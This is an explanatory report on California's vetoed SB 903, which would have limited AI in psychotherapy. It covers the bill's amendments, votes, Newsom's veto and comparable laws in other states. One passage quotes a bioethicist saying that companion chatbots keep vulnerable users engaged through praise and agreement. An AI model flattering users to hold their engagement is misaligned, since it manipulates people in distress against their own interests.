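Both sides argued from the shortage of therapists. Opponents said that when clinicians' time is scarce, software should do as much of the work as it safely can. Teladoc wrote in April that health care providers had used automated intake systems successfully for years. ATA Action predicted that taking tools away from clinicians would worsen patients' outcomes. TechNet made the same case in August when it warned of a "clinician bottleneck."

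Eichert responded that patients most needed protection at intake. He told CalMatters that many behavioral health providers were already advertising their use of AI in triage and were using it "without guardrails". A fast referral doesn't help if it is wrong. For example, if a program sends someone with bipolar disorder to a stress management course, that person may lose weeks before anyone notices the mistake.

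The amendments of 21 August weakened TechNet's objection by exempting standard questionnaires and scheduling from prior approval. A clinic would still have needed approval if AI decided who should be seen sooner or what kind of care a patient needed. In a clinic with a two-month wait, fast software would be most useful for those decisions, but mistakes in them could also do the most harm.

Some of the organizations most exposed to the shortage of clinicians supported the bill, including the County Behavioral Health Directors Association and treatment providers such as Pacific Clinics and Tarzana Treatment Centers. Clark Harvey, whose association represents agencies that employ thousands of behavioral health workers, said the bill balanced consumer protection with access to tools that complement those workers. Their support is some evidence that the limits would have been workable. The hospitals,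 which also have to find enough clinicians, disagreed.

SB 903 would not have left people with no help at all, as some feared, because anyone could still have talked to a general-purpose chatbot. But Jodi Halpern, a bioethicist at the University of California, Berkeley, told CalMatters that people turn to chatbots because they have "unmet needs", and that companies then keep them engaged with tactics such as praise and agreement. This is also a problem for the supporters' case, because if the bill had discouraged clinics from offering AI tools to people on their waiting lists, some of them would probably have used ChatGPT instead, with no clinician involved.

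The opponents' proposals would not have made ChatGPT any safer for those people either, but they would have made it easier for clinics to offer an alternative that a professional had chosen and could monitor. For patients with mild problems, that is a good argument for lighter rules. It is less convincing for patients at risk of suicide, for whom one bad reply or missed warning could be fatal.

Legislators had to choose between two predictions about access to care. Evidence from Illinois, whose 2025 law was Padilla's model for SB 903, might have helped to settle the dispute. In April, the Medical Board of California asked for any studies of the Illinois law, but it doubted that enough time had passed to judge the law's effects.

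### Did professional control serve patients or the profession?

Padilla and his allies argued that the bill would protect consumers and keep AI from displacing licensed professionals, according to CalMatters. He told the Senate committees in a statement that algorithms "are not fit to take over the jobs of human therapists." The National Union of Healthcare Workers saw the bill, along with its own complaint against Kaiser Permanente, as a way to restore clinicians' place in work that algorithms were taking over.

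Other unions also supported the bill, including the California Federation of Labor Unions, SEIU California and the California Conference of Machinists. Therapy chatbots don't threaten machinists' jobs, so organized labor may have seen SB 903 partly as a precedent for limiting AI in other work.

It is reasonable to suspect the sponsors of protecting their own market, though no opponent quoted in the analyses accuses them of it. A licensing law limits who may sell a service, which can keep prices high and shut out useful competitors. The bill would also have created work for licensed professionals, because one of them would have had to approve every AI diagnosis or treatment plan.

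The sponsors replied that clinicians' work itself protects patients. Alafia said that clients who seek therapy put their trust in a human and deserve the training, ethics and legal safeguards that come with a license. On this view, patients lose those safeguards when a company replaces the therapist, even if the company passes on some of the savings. In a fact sheet quoted by the Board of Behavioral Sciences, Padilla warned against putting commercial interests above Californians' wellbeing. The opponents had such interests, since telehealth companies can serve more customers with the same staff if software does part of the work, and hospitals can save on wages.

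The shortage makes it less plausible that therapists in private practice supported the bill simply to limit competition. The Senate business committee cited an American Psychological Association finding that 60% of psychologists could not accept new patients, and a therapist with a full schedule has little to gain from banning a competitor. Therapists employed to assess new patients at a large health system have more reason to worry, because their employer can give that task to software. The union represented therapists who did this work at Kaiser.

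The California Behavioral Health Association also sponsored the bill, though its members are employers that could have saved money by replacing staff with AI. Its support suggests that the bill had a purpose beyond preserving jobs.

The bill's text is mixed evidence on whether it was meant to protect therapists' income. A law meant only to do that would hardly have let federally cleared chatbots treat patients without a professional's approval, or let AI write notes and handle billing, which allows each therapist to see more patients. The consent rule for recordings gave patients more control without reserving any clinical work for therapists.

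The bill's rules on who could approve AI recommendations are harder to explain by patient safety alone, because they excluded most family doctors but allowed supervised trainees. The rules guaranteed mental health professionals a role in every approval but did much less to ensure that patients got a careful review.

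## How the bill was amended, passed and vetoed

Padilla introduced SB 903 on 21 January 2026, and lawmakers amended it on 7 April, 8 June, 2 July and 21 August. No more than one legislator voted against the bill in any committee or floor vote on passing it. LegiScan lists the official counts.

| Date | Who voted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 13 April | Senate business committee | 11–0 |
| 20 April | Senate privacy committee | 8–0 |
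| 14 May | Senate Appropriations Committee | 7–0 |
| 19 May | Full Senate | 39–0 |
| 16 June | Assembly business committee | 17–0 |
| 1 July | Assembly privacy committee | 14–1 |
| 13 August | Assembly Appropriations Committee | 13–0 |
| 30 August | Full Assembly | 74–1 |
| 31 August | Full Senate, agreeing to the Assembly's amendments | 40–0 |

Carl DeMaio, a Republican assemblyman from San Diego, cast both no votes, one in the privacy committee and one on the floor. Four Assembly members did not vote on 30 August. The number of yes votes in the Senate rose from 39 to 40 because Roger Niello, who had not voted in May, voted yes in August.

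Senator Steve Padilla's office gave the Assembly vote as 71–4 in its press release on the bill's passage. Neither the release nor the official record explains the difference. Four members did not vote, so the office may have counted them as opponents, but that would not explain why it reported 71 supporters instead of 74. The official count is more reliable because the Senate's later analysis of the veto lists all 74 supporters by name.

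In each house, the Appropriations Committee put the bill on its suspense file, where it holds bills that would cost the state money until it decides on many of them at once. Bills often fail there without a public explanation. SB 903 came off the Senate's file after ten days and the Assembly's after eight, and neither committee required amendments.

The two Senate floor votes were on very different versions of the bill. In May, senators approved the April version, which banned AI from triaging patients at all. In August, they approved a version that allowed AI triage if a licensed professional reviewed and approved the result.

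### The January and April versions

The January version of the bill would have prohibited anyone from providing or advertising therapy unless a licensed professional conducted it. It would also have barred licensed professionals from letting AI make independent therapeutic decisions or detect emotions, and required them to approve any treatment plan AI generated. CalMatters' legislative database has the text of every version.

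The bill had an exception for FDA-reviewed products from the start. The January version would have allowed a professional to let AI communicate therapeutically with clients if the FDA had approved the product and it complied with federal health privacy law. This exception would have been nearly useless, because the FDA usually clears mental health apps instead of approving them.

The April amendments made the bill stricter in some ways. They extended the limits on AI from licensed professionals to companies and other organizations, so a hospital would not have been able to avoid the limits by running the software itself. They also added the ban on AI triage.

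In other ways, the April version was more lenient. It removed the civil penalty of up to $10,000 and allowed spoken consent to recording. It also changed the FDA exception to cover tools "consistent with" the agency's guidance on low-risk wellness products or clinical support software, so a company that followed the guidance would not have needed the FDA to examine its product. This would have helped a meditation app much more than a chatbot that treated depression, because low-risk wellness products may not claim to treat a disorder.

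A less noticed change in April affected addiction treatment. The January bill had listed registered and certified alcohol and drug counselors among its licensed professionals. The April version replaced that list with the definition of a psychotherapist in the state's Evidence Code, and the 18 groups in the enrolled bill did not include these counselors by name. "Psychotherapy services" still included treatment for substance use disorders, so a clinic staffed mainly by addiction counselors would probably have needed someone else to approve an AI-generated treatment plan. The California Consortium of Addiction Programs and Professionals still supported the bill.

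### June: from a general ban to an advertising ban

The amendments of 8 June changed the bill most. They removed the rule that only licensed professionals could provide or advertise psychotherapy and replaced it with the ban on advertising companion chatbots as psychotherapy. The April version would have made it illegal for a company with no therapists to sell an app that treated depression. After the June amendments, the legality of selling such an app depended much more on what the company claimed about it.

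The June amendments also narrowed the definition of psychotherapeutic communication. The April version had included "offering emotional support, reassurance, or empathy" to someone in distress, feedback meant to promote psychological growth, and conversations meant only to understand or reflect a client's thoughts. The June version removed these examples and covered only communication meant to diagnose or treat a disorder or "concern".

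Suppose a clinic's AI sends appointment reminders, and a patient replies that her father has just died. If the AI answered that it was sorry to hear this, the April version of the bill could have counted the answer as psychotherapeutic communication. The enrolled bill would not have, because the answer was a courtesy rather than treatment. If the AI also recommended an exercise for coping with grief, the enrolled bill probably would have applied, since grief can be a mental health concern without being a disorder.

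Lawmakers narrowed the definition of "psychotherapy services" at the same time. In April the term meant services to "diagnose, treat, or improve" a person's condition. The June version dropped "improve", which excluded many products that help people feel better without treating an illness.

With these narrower definitions, ordinary wellness apps no longer needed an exception. The June version made the FDA exception strict again, allowing an AI tool to communicate therapeutically with patients only if the FDA had approved it for that use. Confusingly, it also exempted from the whole chapter any tool that the FDA had cleared, authorized or approved.

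### July: approval replaces prohibition

The Assembly privacy committee's amendments, dated 2 July, were meant to bring the text closer to Padilla's intent, according to the committee's analysis. They introduced the review requirement in the enrolled bill. The earlier version allowed AI-generated recommendations, assessment results, diagnoses and treatment plans if a professional approved them, but it banned AI outright from making independent decisions, detecting emotions or performing triage. The July version allowed all of these if a professional reviewed and approved them.

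For example, a clinic might want software to listen to video sessions and alert the therapist when a patient sounds more depressed than before. The June version would have prohibited this even if the therapist checked every alert, but the July version would have allowed it.

The committee also deleted the broad FDA exemption and added "or cleared" to the narrow one. The addition gave the narrow exemption some practical value by extending it to products that had gone through clearance, the FDA's more common review.

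But the July version also created a contradiction. A new rule limited providers to using AI for administrative and supplementary support, neither of which could involve psychotherapeutic communication. Another section implied that a chatbot could communicate therapeutically with patients if a professional approved what it did. A clinic that used a chatbot this way might have violated the new rule.

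### August: exemptions for routine tasks

The amendments of 21 August resolved the contradiction by adding "Except as otherwise provided" to the support rule. They also added the exemptions for scoring standard questionnaires, scheduling appointments and suggesting that a person see a professional. The same amendments added the protection for clinicians whose employers require them to use a faulty tool, and gave the director of the Department of Consumer Affairs the power to decide which board handles a complaint.

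These changes came after the last committee hearing, so no committee examined how they would work. That may be why the wording still left some points unclear, such as whether an AI could tell a patient with a high depression score to call a crisis line. The Assembly voted 55 to 17 to suspend one of its rules, which it had to do before it could take up the amendments. That vote was procedural, so the 17 members who voted no did not necessarily oppose the bill.

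The enrolled bill has the same provisions as the version of 21 August. The table compares the main rules across the amendments.

| Rule | 7 April | 8 June | 2 July | 21 August and enrolled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offering psychotherapy | Only if a licensed professional conducts it | No advertising of companion chatbots as psychotherapy | Same, with a definition of companion chatbot | Same as July |
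| Empathy and reassurance | Listed as psychotherapeutic communication | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| AI triage | Banned | Banned | Allowed with approval | Allowed with approval; no approval needed to score a standard questionnaire |
| AI that detects emotions | Banned | Banned | Allowed with approval | Allowed with approval |
| AI that may treat patients through conversation without approval | Tools consistent with FDA guidance on low-risk products or clinical support software | Tools with FDA approval; a separate exemption also covers cleared and authorized tools | Tools with FDA approval or clearance | Same as July |
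| Clinician required to use a faulty tool | Must use it appropriately; employer must deploy it lawfully | Same as April | Must also comply with the chapter | No discipline for violations caused solely by parts outside the clinician's control |
| Training AI on therapy data | Banned | Banned only if inconsistent with other laws | Same as June | Same as June |

### What legislators read about the bill

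Official summaries of the bill included outdated provisions. The Assembly Appropriations Committee's analysis for 5 August described triage and emotion detection as banned outright, a month after the July amendments had allowed both with approval. The Senate's analysis for the final vote began by saying that only licensed professionals could offer psychotherapy, a rule that lawmakers had deleted in June. It also mixed the April and final wording of the FDA exception.

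Legislators who relied on these summaries would have thought they were voting for a stricter bill. The near-unanimous votes therefore show broad support for restricting AI in therapy, but they are weaker evidence that legislators agreed on the details.

### Newsom's veto message

The bill reached Governor Gavin Newsom on 9 September, and he vetoed it three weeks later. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' file on the veto, dated 2 October, includes his full message. Newsom supported Padilla's aim of setting limits on AI in health care and pointed to other legislation he had recently signed. He also argued that AI can let clinicians spend more time with patients or see more of them.

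He gave two reasons for the veto. He said the bill was "overly broad" and would "drastically limit" clinicians' use of tools that already benefit care, partly because "routine screening determinations" would need direct approval. He also said the definition of psychotherapy services was "poorly crafted" and would cover general-purpose AI systems "not even structured or deployed to deliver that care".

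Before giving these reasons, Newsom described SB 903 as a bill that would prohibit using companion chatbots to provide psychotherapy. The enrolled text instead banned advertising such services or purporting to offer them, and it let AI treat patients with a professional's approval or, for some tools, FDA clearance. Newsom's description closely follows the opening summary of the Assembly's floor analysis, which made the same mistake. The difference may have been small in practice, since a clinic can hardly provide a treatment that it isn't allowed to offer to patients.

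### Would the bill have limited clinicians too much?

"Drastically" overstates the bill's effect on most of the AI that therapists use themselves. Under the text on GovBuddy, they could have kept using AI to write notes, bill insurers, track patients' progress and find referrals. They could also have used it to draft diagnoses and treatment plans as long as a professional reviewed and approved them, and a careful therapist would read such drafts anyway.

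The criticism is more accurate for software that works without a clinician. A professional would have had to approve the decisions of a program that sorted hundreds of new patients by urgency. A chatbot that helped patients with treatment exercises would also have needed approval, unless the FDA had cleared it. These tools save time mainly because nobody has to check each output, so the requirement would have removed much of their benefit. Whether that was a fault depends on how often the tools are wrong, and the veto message does not discuss their errors.

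Newsom was right that screening decisions needed approval, but the August amendments had already exempted scoring a standard questionnaire and sending the result to a therapist, the most routine part of screening.

His objection is stronger in family medicine, which he did not mention. The questionnaire exemption applied only if the AI sent the results to a "licensed professional", and the bill's definition of that term left out most family doctors. If a family practice gave every patient a depression questionnaire at their annual checkup and its AI sent the scores to the patient's own doctor, the practice could not have relied on the exemption, even though such screening is very routine.

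The practice could have argued that adding up nine answers is neither screening nor generating an "assessment result", and that simple scoring software is not AI. But lawmakers would have had little reason to exempt scoring if it never needed approval. Adding primary care doctors to the list of professionals would have solved this problem without weakening the review of AI in mental health clinics.

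### Would the bill have covered general-purpose chatbots?

The definition Newsom criticized covered "services provided to diagnose or treat" a mental health or substance use disorder. Most naturally read, it applies only to services provided for that purpose. OpenAI does not provide ChatGPT to treat depression, even if some people use it that way, so an ordinary conversation about feeling depressed would probably not have counted. Newsom's objection fits the April definition better, because a general-purpose chatbot that comforts a lonely user may well "improve" their condition.

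Still, the definition did not mention how a company markets its product, or require a clinic or a professional relationship. If a user asked ChatGPT for a course of cognitive behavioral therapy and ChatGPT provided one, a licensing board could have argued that this was a service to treat a disorder. The bill allowed anyone who provided psychotherapy services to use AI only for support tasks, unless a professional approved other uses. Under the board's reading, this limit would have applied to OpenAI, which could not have had professionals approve millions of conversations.

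Newsom might have made a better case by citing the definition of triage or screening, which was not limited to health care providers. The August exemption for suggesting that a person see a professional may reflect the same concern that the bill could reach general-purpose chatbots.

The enrolled bill probably did not regulate general-purpose chatbots unless a provider used them in care, but a company could not have been certain of this. A single sentence excluding systems that nobody offers for diagnosis or treatment would have removed most of the doubt. Newsom identified this flaw, but he could only sign or veto the bill as it stood.

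In his message, he did not object to the consent rule for AI recordings, the protection for clinicians, the rule on therapy data or the role of the licensing boards. He also did not argue that companies should be free to advertise chatbots as therapists.

### The 2025 veto of AB 1064

Newsom had vetoed another chatbot bill, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1064, for similar reasons a year earlier. The bill, called the Leading Ethical AI Development for Kids Act, would have let companies offer companion chatbots to children only if the products were "not foreseeably capable" of harmful conduct such as encouraging self-harm or engaging in sexual exchanges, according to Lima-Strong.

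This standard was very demanding because a generative chatbot can produce replies its designers did not expect. A company that had tested its product carefully might still have been unable to show that it complied. Newsom wrote that the bill's restrictions were so broad that it "may unintentionally lead to a total ban" for minors, as Newsday (2025) reported. *State rejects AI safety laws as firms threaten exit* (Los Angeles Times, 2025) reports his argument that the state could not prepare young people for a world full of AI by keeping them from using it. It also describes social media advertisements by TechNet and other industry groups urging the public to ask for a veto. TechNet later opposed SB 903 too.

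In both veto messages, Newsom endorsed the bill's goal but said the bill was too broad and worried that it would affect useful products. He also signed less restrictive bills around the time of each veto. Hours before vetoing AB 1064, he signed SB 243, Padilla's companion chatbot law, and in September 2026 he signed AB 1979 and SB 503, which regulate AI in health care.

The objection was stronger against AB 1064, because a company that could not meet that bill's standard would have had to exclude children altogether. SB 903 would have let providers use nearly any AI tool if a professional approved what it did. This could have been slow and expensive, but it was not a ban.

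The laws Newsom signed suggest that he would accept a duty to take reasonable precautions. AB 1979 requires "reasonable steps" to preserve professional judgment, SB 503 requires reasonable efforts to find and reduce bias, and SB 1119, the 2026 law on children's use of companion chatbots, requires reasonable measures against several harms. An organization that takes such precautions can make a mistake without breaking these laws. AB 1064 and SB 903 instead set conditions that had to hold every time. Such conditions are easier to enforce but more expensive to meet.

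In his 2025 message vetoing AB 1064, Newsom promised to develop a bill on children's AI safety the following year that would build on SB 243, according to Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025). He signed SB 1119 eleven months later. In his SB 903 veto message, he encouraged Padilla and the groups involved to "revisit this issue next year" but made no promise of his own, since he was about to leave office.

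### Responses to the veto

The Senate's file on the veto contains no response from Padilla, the bill's sponsors or its opponents. It lists the same organizations for and against the bill as before.

Azra Bihorac, who had written about SB 903 the day before Newsom vetoed it, responded on Nonalgorithmic on 6 October. Bihorac argued that the bill should be considered together with AB 1979 and SB 503, which Newsom signed, and AB 2575, a bill on clinicians who override AI, which he vetoed. Bihorac wrote that California had strengthened the rule that professional judgment stays with clinicians but had not adopted the proposed protections for clinicians who disagree with an algorithm. Bihorac also asked what would make a clinician's independence real when the employer has bought a system and encouraged everyone to use it.

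SB 903 would have protected clinicians from discipline by a licensing board when an employer forced a faulty tool on them, but not from retaliation by the employer. A therapist who refused to approve an AI's recommendations could still have lost their job. AB 2575 dealt with retaliation, so someone who wants therapists to check AI honestly would have had reason to support both bills.

### What a new bill would need

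SB 903 passed with 40 votes in the Senate and 74 in the Assembly, far more than the two-thirds needed to override a veto (27 and 54). But California legislators almost never override a governor, even on popular bills. Newsom vetoed 156 bills in 2023, about 15% of those he received, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press, and none became law by override.

The Legislature does not debate most vetoes. The legislative tracker LegiPlex (2026) shows the usual course for a Senate bill that Newsom vetoed in October 2025. The bill waited for "consideration" until March 2026, when the Senate recorded the veto as sustained and struck the bill from its file. SB 903 had less time, because the two-year session ended two months after its veto.

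Its supporters therefore have to start again with a new bill. The earliest date for introducing one is 7 December 2026, when the new session opens. The bill would go through committees and floor votes in both houses and would need only a simple majority in each. If it passed in 2027, it would normally take effect in January 2028.

Newsom's successor, who takes over in January 2027, would then make the decision. Newsom's last year in office was 2026, according to CalMatters' *What bills did Gavin Newsom sign into law — or veto* (2026). The new governor could sign the same text that Newsom rejected. But the technology companies and hospitals that opposed SB 903 can now quote Newsom's veto message, so a new bill will probably have to address his objections.

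Padilla could meet one objection by excluding general-purpose chatbots that nobody offers as treatment. This would not weaken the bill much, since SB 903 would have done little about them anyway. The exclusion would need careful wording, because if it depended only on what a company claims, the maker of a therapy chatbot could try to qualify by deleting the word "depression" from its website.

Screening will be harder to settle. Newsom objected to requiring approval for routine decisions, while the National Union of Healthcare Workers had pushed for the bill to cover triage. A compromise could let software place patients with mild symptoms and require a clinician to check anyone with signs of suicide risk, psychosis or severe depression. But if the software missed those signs and classified a patient as mild, the patient would never reach the clinician. A bill could reduce that risk by requiring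 clinicians to also review a random sample of the cases classified as mild.

Another option is to split the bill. The advertising ban and the consent rule do not depend on the review requirement, and Newsom did not criticize either rule directly. They would be easier to pass on their own, but the union would not get what it most wanted. Opponents could argue that AB 1979 protects professional judgment from January 2027 and that the state should see how it works first. The sponsors' best reply is that AB 1979 does not specify whether triage needs a licensed person, so a clinic may not learn the answer until a board takes it to court.

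## How other states and the federal government regulate AI therapy

Illinois, Nevada and Utah each passed a law on AI therapy in 2025. Illinois reserves therapy for licensed professionals, Nevada restricts what AI companies may claim and sell, and Utah lets companies offer therapy chatbots if they follow rules on disclosure, privacy and advertising. SB 903 took its name and much of its wording from the Illinois law, but the enrolled bill was considerably more permissive.

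### Illinois: therapy only from licensed people

Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* took effect in August 2025. It bars individuals, corporations and other entities from providing, advertising or offering therapy to the public in the state unless a licensed professional conducts it. A software company therefore cannot sell a chatbot there as a treatment for depression, whatever it calls the product.

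The Act also limits how licensed professionals use AI. They may use it for administrative tasks and supplementary support, such as preparing therapy notes, and they remain fully responsible for what it produces. They must review and approve any treatment plan it drafts. They cannot let it make independent therapeutic decisions, detect emotions or communicate therapeutically with clients.

Illinois counts reassurance and empathy in response to distress as therapeutic communication, and it defines therapy to include services that "improve" a person's mental health. SB 903 contained similar wording until June 2026. Newsom's complaint that SB 903 would cover general-purpose AI therefore applies more to the Illinois Act than to the bill he vetoed. A company like OpenAI could argue that it does not offer ChatGPT as therapy, and the Act exempts public self-help materials that do not purport to be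 therapy.

The Illinois Act's definition of licensed professionals excludes physicians. Legislators probably wanted to exempt psychiatrists from the limits on AI, but the Act allows only licensed professionals to conduct therapy, so read literally, it bars psychiatrists from offering therapy at all. Illinois is unlikely to enforce it that way. SB 903 avoided the problem by listing psychiatrists.

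### How SB 903 differed from the Illinois Act

| Subject | Illinois Act | SB 903 (enrolled) |
|---|---|---|
| Offering therapy without a licensed professional | Prohibited | No general ban, but companies could not advertise companion chatbots as psychotherapy |
| AI that communicates therapeutically with patients | Prohibited | Allowed if a licensed professional reviewed and approved it |
| Products cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | No exception | Could communicate with patients without approval if they also complied with federal health privacy law |
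| AI that detects emotions | Prohibited | Allowed with approval |
| AI triage | Not mentioned | Allowed with approval |
| Consent to AI recording | In writing, on paper or electronically | Spoken or written, and documented in the record |
| Research | No exemption | Exempted for academic and nonprofit institutions |
| Fines | Up to $10,000 per violation | None set by the bill |

Suppose a clinic wants to give patients a chatbot that coaches them through anxiety exercises between sessions. Illinois would prohibit this even if a therapist approved the chatbot's messages, because the Act bans any direct therapeutic communication between AI and a client. A therapist could probably edit and send a message drafted by AI, since the therapist would be the one communicating. Under SB 903, the chatbot could have sent the message itself once a professional approved it.

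The lack of an FDA exception in Illinois may soon matter more. In June 2026, UpDoc announced that the FDA had cleared its product, which uses a large language model to talk to patients between appointments and adjust their medication doses within limits set by a clinician. Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker* (2026) describes this as the first clearance for a patient-facing product of this kind. UpDoc's product is not a therapy chatbot, but if the FDA cleared a similar product to treat depression through conversation, an Illinois clinic still could not use it that way. SB 903 would have let a California clinic do so without approving each message.

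Illinois's consent rule covers only licensed professionals who record or transcribe therapy sessions. SB 903's rule would have applied to everyone, including a company that used AI to record a screening call.

The two laws differ most in how a state could act against a software company. The Illinois Department of Financial and Professional Regulation can investigate a company, hold a hearing and impose the fine itself, based on the degree of harm and the circumstances. Its order has the force of a court judgment. In California, a licensing board would have had to seek an injunction or use its limited powers over unlicensed practice.

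The Illinois Act was already stricter than SB 903 on most points, including the form of consent, when Manatt wrote over the summer that SB 903 would be the country's most restrictive law on AI in mental health. Manatt's reason was that the bill required consent for AI recording and for triage, but California lawmakers had by then amended it to allow AI triage with a professional's approval.

### Nevada: limits on claims and products

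The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025), or AB 406, has applied since 1 July 2025. Its main rules prohibit "artificial intelligence providers", meaning anyone who operates or provides an AI system, from stating or implying that their AI can give professional mental health care. Providers also may not call it a therapist, counselor, psychiatrist, doctor or anything similar.

The ban on such titles in Nevada's AB 406 expressly covers avatars, as well as a chatbot's own statements if the provider knowingly causes or programs them. A role-play platform that created a character named "Psychologist" would have trouble defending it, because the law has no exception for fiction or disclaimers. If a user had created the character, the platform could argue that it had not knowingly made the claim. SB 903 left it unclear whether a chatbot's statements about itself counted.

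Nevada's AB 406 also bans providers from offering an AI system "specifically programmed" to deliver a service that would count as professional mental health care if a human provided it. The maker of an "AI therapist" app could have satisfied SB 903's advertising ban by rewriting its advertisements, but in Nevada it might also have to change the app. AB 406's product ban probably doesn't cover ChatGPT because OpenAI designed it for many uses.

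Advertising still matters in Nevada, because AB 406 protects self-help products that do not purport to offer professional care. The developer of an app that teaches exercises from cognitive behavioral therapy could claim that it is a self-help product. That claim becomes weaker the more the app presses users to discuss their own symptoms and tailors a course of treatment to them.

Each violation of these rules carries a penalty of up to $15,000, compared with $10,000 in Illinois. A state health agency investigates violations and can sue for the penalty.

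Nevada is also stricter with clinicians than SB 903 would have been. Clinicians there may not use AI in providing care directly to a patient, but they may use it for administrative work such as scheduling, billing and organizing session notes. AI-drafted treatment plans are probably illegal, since they are hardly administrative work. SB 903 would have allowed them with a professional's approval. Nevada clinicians must also check AI-generated session notes for accuracy, a step SB 903 did not generally require. A clinician who breaks these rules faces discipline by a licensing board. Nevada's AB 406 has no special rule on patient consent.

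Public schools in Nevada may not use AI to do the mental health work of counselors, school psychologists or social workers. The state's education department must write a policy for staff who use AI while counseling students, including a way to check whether the tools are accurate and effective.

The libertarian Reason Foundation's *Nevada's ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* argues that AB 406 could prematurely deny residents a "safe and effective treatment." The objection has some force, because a chatbot with good trial results would be as illegal as an untested one. But even the Therabot trial, the best evidence so far, does not show that a chatbot would be safe without staff monitoring it.

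### Utah: therapy chatbots under conditions

The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2025), or HB 452, took effect on 7 May 2025. It allows companies to supply "mental health chatbots" and regulates how they do so. A chatbot falls into this category if it uses generative AI to hold conversations like those between a client and a therapist, and if its supplier represents, or a reasonable person would believe, that it can provide therapy or help with a mental health condition. HB 452 excludes chatbots that only give scripted output and tools that only connect people with human therapists.

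The "reasonable person" test means a company cannot avoid HB 452 just by deleting "therapy" and "depression" from its website. A new California bill could use the same test to exclude general-purpose chatbots without excluding therapy apps that avoid such terms. The test is less predictable for ChatGPT, since many reasonable people believe it can help them manage anxiety.

A supplier in Utah must tell users that the chatbot is AI before they first use it, when they return after more than seven days, and whenever they ask. It may not sell or share users' messages or identifiable health information, with a few exceptions, such as when a health care provider requests the health information with the user's consent. The chatbot must label any advertising in its conversations, and the supplier may not use what people tell the chatbot to choose advertisements for other products, so mentioning insomnia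 should not lead to an advertisement for sleeping pills.

The state's Division of Consumer Protection can fine suppliers up to $2,500 per violation. It can also go to court, where a judge can order a supplier to give up money it made by breaking the law. Violating an order can cost another $5,000.

Under HB 452, a supplier accused of practicing without a license also has a defense if it has filed a written safety policy with the state and followed it. The policy must describe how licensed therapists help develop and review the chatbot, how the chatbot responds to an acute risk of physical harm, and how the supplier puts users' safety ahead of engagement and profit. The supplier must also keep records of its underlying AI models and training data.

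The hardest condition to meet is the one on testing, which requires the supplier to have procedures to ensure that the chatbot's output poses no greater risk than therapy with a licensed therapist. A company could compare its chatbot's answers with therapists' answers to the same messages, as the Stanford researchers did, but rare dangers in long conversations would be much harder to measure.

This approach is weak because the safety policy is optional. A supplier without one loses a possible defense but does not violate HB 452, which has no separate requirement to respond to suicidal users. California's 2025 companion chatbot law is stricter on this point because it requires a suicide protocol for a chatbot to operate. SB 903 would have relied on a professional's review to make therapy chatbots safer, while Utah offers companies a possible legal defense if they adopt their own safety policies.

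Utah has also loosened its rules for individual companies. According to Manatt, the state agreed in March 2026 to give an AI psychiatry company relief from some regulations. In April, the state's medical licensing board called for the suspension of a prescription renewal pilot set up under an earlier agreement, saying officials had not consulted it before the launch. The state refused to stop the pilot but promised to consult the board on future health care agreements.

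The table applies the three 2025 laws and SB 903 to the same products.

| Product | Illinois | Nevada | Utah | SB 903 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A generative AI app sold to treat depression, with no clinicians | Illegal | Illegal | Legal under HB 452 if it follows the disclosure, privacy and advertising rules, though the company may need the defense against licensing claims | A professional would have had to approve its treatment, unless the FDA had cleared it. The company could not have advertised it as therapy if it was a companion chatbot |
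| ChatGPT answering a user who feels depressed | Probably legal, but the broad definition of therapy leaves some doubt | Probably legal unless OpenAI presents it as professional care | Legal, but the rules for mental health chatbots might apply | Probably unaffected |
| AI that drafts a treatment plan for a therapist | Legal if the therapist reviews and approves the plan | Probably illegal | HB 452 does not address it | A professional would have had to review and approve the plan |

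### The laws of 2026

Seven states had banned AI therapy chatbots by 10 November 2026, according to *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026). Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont acted in 2026, joining Illinois and Nevada.

Not all seven states have a true ban. Tennessee prohibits developing or deploying AI that presents itself as a qualified mental health professional, according to *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026). An app that offers help with depression but clearly says it is not a professional might still be legal there.

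Missouri probably belongs on the list if Tennessee does. *Missouri* (2026), a guide to the state's AI law, describes a ban on advertising AI as able to provide therapy or diagnose mental illness, due to take effect on 28 August. The guide places this ban in HB 2372, a broad health care bill, while Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) places a ban on AI therapy chatbots in another bill, SB 1019. Governor Mike Kehoe signed both bills, according to the Missouri Governor's Office's *Governor Kehoe Signs Healthcare Legislation into Law*. He signed HB 2372 on 13 July (Missouri Governor's Council on Disability, 2026).

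More states are adopting rules on what chatbots may claim than any other kind of rule on AI therapy. Manatt counted six 2026 laws that prohibit chatbots from presenting themselves as mental health care providers, in Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska. Tennessee and Missouri bring the year's total to eight states. Many of these rules are part of broader chatbot laws. Nebraska's law, for example, also requires chatbots to disclose that they are AI and prohibits services from claiming to be designed for professional mental health care, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy.

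Fewer states have followed Illinois's approach, but they have adopted much more of it. Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island and Vermont reserve therapy for licensed people in some form. Manatt found that Illinois's framework heavily influenced the 2026 bills on AI in clinical care. Lawmakers in 27 states introduced 46 such bills, and six states enacted seven of them. That count covers all of health care, so it includes laws unrelated to therapy.

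The new laws also go beyond the Illinois Act in places:

- Colorado prohibits public and private insurers from paying for psychotherapy performed by AI. Its therapy law took effect on 12 August 2026.
- Maine treats offering AI therapy without a licensed professional as an unfair trade practice. Before AI records a session, clients must also learn how the tool will store the data, whether it will use the data for training, and how it will delete the data when treatment ends. The law took effect on 29 July.
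- Vermont lets mental health professionals use AI tools that comply with federal health privacy law if the professionals review and approve any mental health services. Companies may also offer AI services as part of a study overseen by an ethics or privacy board. The law took effect on 17 June.

Vermont's law is the closest to SB 903. Both rely on a professional's approval and allow for research. Vermont also allows medical-device software if a professional prescribes or recommends it, while SB 903 did not require a prescription for an FDA-cleared chatbot.

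According to Manatt, Rhode Island's therapy law took effect on 22 June 2026, the day it was enacted, but Becker's Behavioral Health gives the effective date as 1 January 2027. A therapist there would be wise to follow the earlier date.

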